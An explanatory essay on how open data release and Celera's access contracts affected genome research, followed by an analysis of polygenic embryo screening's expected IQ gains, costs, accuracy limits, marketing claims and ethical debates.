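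DNA is a long chain made of four kinds of chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing means finding their order. The human genome has about three billion of these letters. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries instructions for making a protein.

### Release within a day

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of its human sequencing. Laboratories in Germany, France, Japan and China also took part.

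About 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda in February 1996 to plan the work. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had been sequencing the DNA of a small worm, proposed that large laboratories put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters online, preferably each day. Worm researchers had long shared data before publication because it helped them catch errors and avoid duplicating work. The attendees endorsed the proposal, and the project adopted a rule that laboratories should release sequence within 24 hours.

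The rule was also a defence against patents. An invention has to be new to be patented, so a sequence was much harder to patent once it was online.

Public bodies and companies had not always been on opposite sides over openness. In 1991 the NIH applied for patents on gene fragments that Craig Venter and his colleagues had sequenced there. The patent office rejected the first applications, and the NIH gave up in 1994. The drug company Merck, by contrast, paid for Waterston's laboratory to publish gene fragments within 48 hours, free to everyone, because it feared that other firms' patents would obstruct its own research.

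Laboratories didn't always follow the 24-hour rule, and in 1997 some centres were still releasing data only every three months. Some scientists, including Venter, objected that the rule would spread unchecked data. The NIH couldn't simply ban patents, because US law lets universities and companies own what they invent with federal money. Instead, it made rapid release a condition of its sequencing grants and warned that it would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of sequence.

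### Celera's method and its contracts

In May 1998 Venter launched Celera, which planned to sequence the genome within three years. Celera used shotgun sequencing: it broke DNA at random into short pieces, read them and had a computer put them back in order. If one piece is GATTAC and another is TACCGA, the shared TAC suggests that they fit together as GATTACCGA.

The human genome contains many repeats, so the computer can easily join the wrong pieces. The public project also used the shotgun method, but it first worked out where larger sections belonged and then broke up one section at a time. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, which saved time but made the pieces harder to assemble. According to *Academic medical centers as innovation ecosystems to address population –omics challenges*, two academics had devised this strategy, and the public project had helped produce much of the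 sequencing technology. Celera also used the public project's data, which anyone could download, in its own draft.

The two sides published their drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing but kept control of its data through contracts, which the economist Heidi Williams describes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). Anyone could view the data for free after agreeing not to pass them on or use them commercially. University scientists could use them for research and publish the results. Larger institutions could buy fuller access. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for it, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to make a commercial product with the data had to negotiate a licence.

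The public project was still under way, and Celera's customers knew it would have sequenced all of the company's genes by 2003, so they were paying for a head start of about two years at most. Venter said the drug companies "didn't want to wait for it."

### What happened to the genes Celera held

In a list of 27,882 human genes, Williams identified 1,682 (about 6%) that Celera had sequenced before the public project did. Celera's contracts covered these genes from 2001 until the public project sequenced them again, in 2002 or 2003. She counted the scientific papers on each gene up to 2009, and checked whether researchers had linked it to a trait or disease and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it.

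The table compares Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. The last column gives the estimated effect of Celera's control, as a percentage of the average for all genes, after adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene by 2000.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −15% |
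| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | −35% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | −21% |
| Use in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | −23% |

Williams estimates that research and product development fell by roughly 20 to 30%. Without the adjustment, the gap would be about 1,400 papers and 40 tests.

The adjustment matters because some public laboratories had started with genes they already thought medically important, such as the one for Huntington's disease. Celera's genes were partly those left over, so scientists might have studied them less no matter who held them. Counting earlier papers accounts for some of this difference between the genes, but probably not all of it.

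Williams therefore also compared each gene with itself over time. A gene's scientific interest presumably changes little between 2001 and 2004, so a rise in research when the contracts stop applying is harder to attribute to the gene itself. On this comparison, Celera's control reduced output by 0.11 papers per gene each year, about 45% of the average, and lowered the chance of a tentative link by eight percentage points. The number of papers rose in the first year after a gene became public and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had merely been saving up their results until the restrictions ended, it should have risen and then fallen.

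She also compared two groups of Celera's genes, the 1,047 that became public in 2002 and the 635 that became public in 2003. Scientists had written about as much on each group before 2001, so the public project doesn't seem to have picked the more promising genes first. The genes released in 2003 soon caught up in papers per year, but for years afterwards researchers knew of fewer links for them. The results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of Celera's control and never making it up, though in some years the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

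### What could bias the estimate

The evidence on products is weaker than the evidence on research. Williams knew which genes had diagnostic tests only as of 2009, so she couldn't check whether tests appeared once a gene became public. The 23% in the table relies on comparing different genes, and that comparison is the most likely to mislead because Celera's genes were the ones the public project had not yet sequenced.

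Scientists may also have switched to other genes instead of doing less work. Suppose two equal groups of genes would each have had 100 papers written about them, and the contracts shift ten papers from one group to the other. The gap between the groups is then 20 papers, although the total is still 200. Williams acknowledges this possibility. If the scientists' first choices were the better projects, society would still lose something, but less than the gap suggests.

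When a gene was released, its legal terms changed, but it also appeared in the public database that most researchers already used, so some of the increase may have come from convenience.

There are good reasons, though, to think the contracts themselves put people off. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her sharing Celera's data with her own graduate students. Companies usually negotiated licences after making a discovery, when they had already spent money on the research, and this weakened their bargaining position. They also had to describe their ideas to Celera, which was developing gene-based products itself and might copy them.

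### Why patents seem to have done less harm

A later study of gene patents, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), reached a different result. It matched the gene sequences claimed in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented, so simply comparing the two groups could have made patents appear to encourage research.

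To avoid this, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which affects an applicant's chance of getting a patent for reasons that have little to do with the gene. With either method, they found that gene patents had on average no important effect on later innovation.

This doesn't contradict the Celera result. A patent restricts how people use an invention, but the application has to describe the invention and is normally published, so other scientists can read the sequence whether or not the patent is granted. University researchers also often ignore patents, and owners rarely sue them. Celera's customers had to accept its terms before they saw the data, and they couldn't freely share the data with others. The terms of access seem to have mattered more than the company's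 claim of ownership.

Sampat and Williams also measured something narrower than the overall effect of allowing gene patents. A company deciding whether to work on a gene may worry about a pending application as much as a granted one, which would affect both of the groups they compared. An average effect close to zero can hide a few patents that did a lot of harm because their owners enforced them.

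Myriad Genetics enforced its patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which certain mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and stopped other American laboratories from selling tests for them. Its own test cost more than $3,000. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that nobody can patent a natural stretch of DNA just for isolating it, although DNA made in the laboratory can still qualify, as *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research* explains. Rival laboratories announced their own tests the same day. A patent can therefore keep a test expensive and prevent patients from getting a second opinion, even if it has little effect on how many papers scientists write.

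The ruling applies only in the United States. European patents can still cover a gene sequence if someone has produced it by a technical process and shown an industrial use for it. The ruling also did not make Myriad share what it had learned from testing patients, such as which rare mutations are dangerous. Myriad had stopped giving this information to public databases years earlier. *Ethical, legal, and social issues in the Earth BioGenome Project* notes that many countries let companies protect sequence data as trade secrets, a form of control closer to Celera's than a patent is.

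### Did Celera speed up the public project?

A few months after Celera's launch, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner. It met the new date. According to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, the project had sequenced less than 15% of the genome in 11 years before competition led it to commit far more resources.

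The 15% figure makes the project look slower than it was. It had spent its early years mapping the chromosomes, and the NIH only began its pilot programme for large-scale human sequencing in 1996. Sulston and Waterston already thought they could finish before 2005. Better sequencing machines also arrived in the late 1990s, and Celera's parent company sold them to the public laboratories too. The project would probably have sped up without Celera, but the timing of the change makes it hard to believe that the competition had no effect.

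Even a slightly earlier free release of the genome could outweigh the harm from the contracts. Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or roughly 2,300 years of restricted access in total. Releasing all 27,882 genes freely just one month earlier would give researchers about the same extra access. This comparison treats every gene as equally useful, but Celera's genes were probably less promising than average, and its contracts reduced research on them without stopping it.

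Williams's estimate compares Celera's genes with the same genes under open terms, and she doesn't claim that the world would have been better off without Celera. She suggests that a public body could have paid Celera a lump sum to release the genes, which might have preserved the benefit of competition without the loss of research. But Celera's investors would have needed some assurance of payment before investing, and nobody was offering that in 1998.

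### What it took to have a public rival

Without the public project, Celera could have charged for far more than 6% of the genes, and for much longer than two years. In 2005 Celera stopped selling subscriptions to its genome data and made its sequence public. Researchers have since used the free genome for work ranging from cancer tests to polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.

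The US government puts the cost of the whole public project at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, while Celera's backers invested roughly $300 million. This does not mean the company was nine times as efficient, because the public money also paid for the chromosome maps, the genomes of several other species and years of work on methods, much of which Celera could use. But a government that wanted only a quick draft in 1998 could have left the job to the company on the basis of those figures.

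Within days of Celera's announcement, the Wellcome Trust promised about £110 million more for sequencing. It could act quickly because it had its own endowment and did not need a vote in Parliament or a return for shareholders. In March 2000, President Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, also backed the project, jointly calling for scientists everywhere to have free access to the raw sequence. Maxson Jones and colleagues add that Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to policies that conflicted with the daily release of sequence data, because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust could exclude laboratories that refused.

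The funders also had the advantage of a finite task. Once the public project had sequenced a gene, no company could make that sequence obsolete with a new product the following year. The makers of a public AI model such as Apertus, by contrast, have to keep raising money for new versions.

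## Embryo screening for intelligence and health

Several American companies now use DNA to rank embryos by predicted health, height and intelligence. Parents who choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence out of five can expect an average gain of roughly three to six IQ points. That is too little to create a genetic upper class in one generation, but the screening is expensive and some of the companies' claims go well beyond their evidence.

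### From the laboratory to a ranking

Screening requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A woman takes hormones that ripen several eggs at once, a doctor collects the eggs, and laboratory staff fertilise them. After about five days the staff take a few cells from each healthy-looking embryo for DNA testing and freeze the embryos. The parents later choose one, and a doctor transfers it to the womb.

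Clinics have tested embryos since the 1990s to avoid single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Polygenic screening, which covers traits that depend on many genes, went on sale only in 2019, according to nayafia's *What embryo selection can't do (yet)*. This screening doesn't always need a special laboratory. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* describes how the company reconstructs an embryo's genome from its parents' genomes and a routine chromosome test. Parents can therefore use their local clinic, which would also make a national ban harder to enforce.

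To build a polygenic score, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with the trait. Suppose each copy of one variant is associated with 0.3 more points and each copy of another with 0.2 fewer. If an embryo has two copies of the first and one of the second, these variants add 0.4 points to its score. The company Nucleus Genomics uses about seven million variants for intelligence, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

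The researchers then test the score on people whose data they didn't use to build it. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* warns that most studies compare unrelated people, which can mislead. For example, some variants may be more common in families that own many books. A score would then predict which children do well at school even if those variants had no effect on the children themselves. One couple's embryos would all grow up with the same books, so the fairer test is whether the score predicts differences between siblings.

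### How many IQ points?

The expected gain is the difference between the top-scoring embryo and the average one:

gain = *E* × *r* × *σ* ÷ √2

*E* is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, where *n* is the number of embryos. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. *r* is the score's correlation with the trait, and *r*² is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains. *σ* is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 for IQ. The formula includes √2 because siblings' scores vary less than those of unrelated people.

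A score that explains 5% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.224. With five embryos the gain is 1.16 × 0.224 × 15 ÷ 1.41, or about 2.8 points.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from selecting among five simulated embryos, using a score that explained 4.3% of the variance. Newer scores explain more. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus's latest score explains about 19% of the variance between siblings. Herasight's explained about 21% in a test on 4,642 pairs of siblings. The table applies the formula to both.

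| Score | Best of 2 embryos | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains 5% | 1.3 points | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Nucleus (19%) | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Herasight (21%) | 2.7 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The people in these tests had answered only 13 reasoning questions in a few minutes, so luck affected their results. Both companies adjusted the correlation upwards in their figures to estimate how well the score predicts underlying ability. This method is standard, and reasonable if the errors are random. Without it, Herasight's gain for five embryos falls from 5.6 points to 4.4.

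The correction may also explain part of a dispute with critics. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical newsletter post, puts the maximum gain from ten embryos at about six points, even with the best possible score of this kind. Herasight's uncorrected result is 5.8 points.

Generating more embryos brings diminishing returns. Choosing from 1,000 embryos would only about double the gain from choosing from ten. A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, often fewer for older women, and some of these never lead to a birth.

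Parents also rarely care about only one trait. Karavani and colleagues show that if parents give equal weight to several unrelated traits, the gain in each is divided by the square root of the number of traits. A couple who give equal weight to intelligence and three unrelated health risks would get half of the 5.4 points. Parents therefore can't expect one child to have all the gains that the companies list separately for each trait.

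How much any one family gains also depends a lot on luck. Karavani and colleagues used data from 28 large families with grown-up children to test what would have happened if the parents had selected for height. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five. The score explained about 24% of the variance in height, more than either company claims for intelligence.

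### Less accurate outside Europe

Researchers build these scores mostly from the DNA of people of European ancestry. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but are useful because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that does. In another population, the two may occur together less often, which would make the first a poorer guide to the second.

Herasight measured this loss in American children. The score's effect was 66% as large in African American children as in white children, and 59% as large in East Asian American children. If the loss is the same between siblings, the expected gain from five embryos would fall from 5.6 points to about 3.7 for African American families and 3.3 for East Asian American families. The East Asian American figure comes from only 136 children and could be far off. If companies charge everyone the same, parents in these groups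 would pay as much as white parents for a smaller expected gain.

### What the companies sell

Nucleus has raised its prices. It launched the product at $5,999 in June 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. By November it charged $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, according to To Vima's *Μωρά «κατά παραγγελία»* (2025). CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported in December 2026 that one customer had paid about $10,000. The product has also expanded to cover about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Herasight's prices come from a comment on *The Practical Guide to Superbabies*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

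| | Nucleus | Herasight | Orchid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $9,000 to $10,000 | $50,000, or about $20,000 for health only | $2,500 per embryo in 2025 |
| Predicts intelligence | Yes | Only in the $50,000 version | No, it concentrates on disease |
| Evidence made public | Tests of nine disease scores, company paper on intelligence | Tests of 17 disease scores, journal article on intelligence | Journal article on reading embryos' DNA |
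| Investors include | Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Alexis Ohanian's Seven Seven Six | Little reported | Anne Wojcicki, Brian Armstrong |

Nucleus had raised only about $32 million by January 2025. A small company can enter this market because others had already paid for much of the expensive work. Both intelligence scores rely on UK Biobank, a store of DNA and health data from half a million volunteers, funded by British public bodies and the Wellcome Trust. Incumbents are therefore not the only companies that can afford this technology, although some investors in it, such as Founders Fund, also back AI and brain implants.

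The companies have published more than critics sometimes suggest. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025) reports Nucleus's tests on relatives, and *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* does the same for Herasight. The companies released both as preprints, without peer review. Herasight's study of intelligence was peer reviewed, but the company kept its method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score. One of the three reviewers recommended rejection for that reason.

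Nucleus claims more in its advertising than its research supports. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that its model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who skipped the test would, on average, get an average embryo, so the expected gain is about seven points, or about five for a typical couple with five embryos. The company also claimed on subway posters that IQ is 50% genetic, but that figure describes differences across a population, not how much a test can predict.

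In September 2026 the advertising industry's own watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. According to Freedom Bunker, the watchdog found that the evidence "failed to establish the accuracy of identifying the highest-IQ embryo". Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog can't fine a company, and companies don't need approval from any American regulator to sell embryo scores. In December 2025 the main professional body for American fertility doctors had concluded that polygenic screening "should not be used clinically at this time".

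### Health claims and absolute risk

Nucleus Genomics said in *Genomics Goes Public* (2025) that couples with five embryos could expect to cut the risk of common diseases such as Alzheimer's by more than half. Such large reductions are possible in theory. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (2021), Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues found that choosing the embryo with the lowest risk score could reduce relative risk substantially, but only avoiding embryos with very high scores did little.

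The size of the benefit also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a disease affects one person in 100, and selection halves the risk. The child's chance of avoiding it rises from 99% to 99.5%, and 200 couples would have to select to prevent one case. If the parents have the disease, the child's starting risk may be much higher, and the same test would help far more. Couples who select against several diseases at once face the same trade-off as with intelligence, and will usually get less than the advertised reduction in risk for each.

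Selection may also have unwanted effects. Karavani and colleagues warned that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia. Herasight found no increase in autistic traits among American children with high intelligence scores, which is reassuring about autism but doesn't rule out other problems.

### Could it create a genetic upper class?

Critics fear that rich families will buy a biological advantage and pass it on. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* recalls the film *Gattaca*, in which society is divided into genetic haves and have-nots.

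The price excludes most people. An IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars, and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, doesn't cover it. If a cycle costs $20,000, a couple would pay about $30,000 for IVF and screening with Nucleus and $70,000 with Herasight. The Herasight total is more than four-fifths of a typical American household's annual income. WYSU (2026) reports that some customers already need IVF because of infertility, while others go through it only to screen their embryos. Those who already need IVF pay extra only for the test.

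A gain of 5.4 IQ points would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. IVF accounts for about 2.6% of American births, so if all those parents selected for intelligence, the national average would rise by about 0.14 points. Rich children already have larger advantages than this. The economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman found that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend an elite private university as middle-class children with the same test scores.

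A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the share of people with very high scores. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 5.4 points, about one in 240 would, or three times as many. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, has used a similar figure to promote embryo screening, describing a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". Even if that were right, nearly all the selected children would still have IQs below 145. MIT also has a fixed number of places, so any extra places for screened children would come at the expense of other applicants.

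The advantage would also fade unless families kept selecting. If a child with a 5.4-point gain has children with someone whose parents didn't select, those children would inherit about half of it, or 2.7 points, and the next generation about 1.3. But if screened people mostly had children with one another and selected again each time, they could add about 5.4 points per generation and be 16 points ahead after three. That gap would be large, but reaching it would take most of a century and require the scores to keep working equally well. The inequality argument is weak for the children born now, but stronger for a closed group that keeps buying the service.

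Better technology could shorten that time, though improving the scores alone wouldn't be enough. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the effect of common variants. A score that captured all of it would raise the gain from five embryos to only about seven points. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes growing eggs from ordinary body cells as a priority for Herasight. This method could give parents many more embryos to choose from.

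### Will it get cheaper?

Bostrom replies that early buyers pay for improvements that later reach everyone. The LessWrong comment predicts the same for embryo screening. Herasight's cheaper health-only version is a small step in that direction, but it leaves out intelligence, the trait most relevant to fears of inequality. Reading DNA has become far cheaper, but IVF still requires skilled staff and a demanding medical procedure, so the total cost may fall slowly.

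A public health system could make embryo screening free for patients. England's National Health Service already pays for single-gene embryo testing for some couples, and Israel funds IVF generously. But no country appears to offer polygenic screening for intelligence through its public system. Britain limits embryo testing to listed serious conditions, and Israel and China didn't allow it for traits such as intelligence when Karavani and colleagues reviewed the law in 2019. These bans prevent an unequal market at home, but they also stop public systems from offering the screening to everyone, and rich couples can still go abroad for it.

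For now, public money would also be better spent elsewhere. A government that wanted to raise children's test scores could spend the $30,000 on tutoring a child who already exists, without asking a woman to undergo IVF.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Screening can only choose among the combinations of genes the parents produce, while editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. Preventive, a San Francisco company researching embryo editing, has raised about $30 million. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu* names OpenAI's Sam Altman, his husband Oliver Mulherin and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong among the company's backers. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. Its founder says it is only doing laboratory research and will publish the results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials.

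Cathy Tie co-founded another editing company, Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 because of what she called "co-founder conflict", according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. She then started Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin is testing editing tools on cells from embryos donated by families with severe genetic disorders.

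American law doesn't allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because Congress has barred the FDA since 2015 from considering applications to do so. Congress has also banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos since 1996, but privately funded laboratory research is legal in most states. Lawmakers therefore left the work to private investors. A public laboratory might have had less reason to hurry towards a product, and would have had to explain its aims to the public.

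The companies present editing as a way to prevent disease. Most couples who carry a single-gene disease can already avoid passing it on by screening their embryos, so editing would mainly help the few who can't produce an unaffected embryo. That small market gives investors a reason to hope for wider uses. Editing for intelligence remains remote, because each variant has a tiny effect and a large gain would require many edits, each with some risk of damage. Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) reports the companies' claim that editing could cost as little as $5,000 if the law changed, but parents would still need to pay for IVF.

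### Parents, companies and children

A company can charge more if parents believe its test works for many traits, but parents need to know how little it may tell them about their own embryos. Competition won't easily correct this, because parents must wait years to see how intelligent their child is and will never meet the children they might have had from the other embryos. Many could be satisfied with a useless score. Rivals have a reason to expose one another, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a generally sympathetic review, covers Herasight's accusations against Nucleus. Independent tests on siblings, with results for each ancestry group, would protect parents better.

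A child can't consent to being screened as an embryo, but nobody consents to how they are conceived. She also would not exist if her parents had chosen a different embryo, so it is hard to say the choice harmed her. She might still suffer if her parents expected brilliance because they had paid for it. The consent objection has more force against editing, because a mistake would injure a child who could have been born without it, and she could pass the damage on to her own children.

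Disability-rights advocates object to what selection implies about disabled people. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, argued that it reduces a future person to one trait, and that many of the disadvantages of disability come from how society treats disabled people. Nucleus has offered to compare embryos' risk of autism, and an autistic adult may reasonably take this to mean that it is better if people like him aren't born. If fewer disabled children were born, those who were might also have fewer allies in asking for schools and services. Parents can reply that wanting to spare a child an illness implies no contempt for people who have it, just as taking folic acid in pregnancy doesn't insult people with spina bifida. That reply is more convincing for a painful disease than for autism or low intelligence.

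The case for parental choice is strongest for couples who need IVF anyway. Somebody has to decide which embryo to transfer first, and clinics usually go by how the embryos look under a microscope. Sadeghi told CBS News that every parent has a right to choose, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu has gone further, arguing that parents ought to select the child likely to have the best life. The worst crimes of the eugenics movement came from governments that forced people not to have children, which is very different from a couple choosing among their own embryos. But if the embryo with the highest intelligence score looks less healthy than the others, choosing it may reduce the couple's chance of having a baby.
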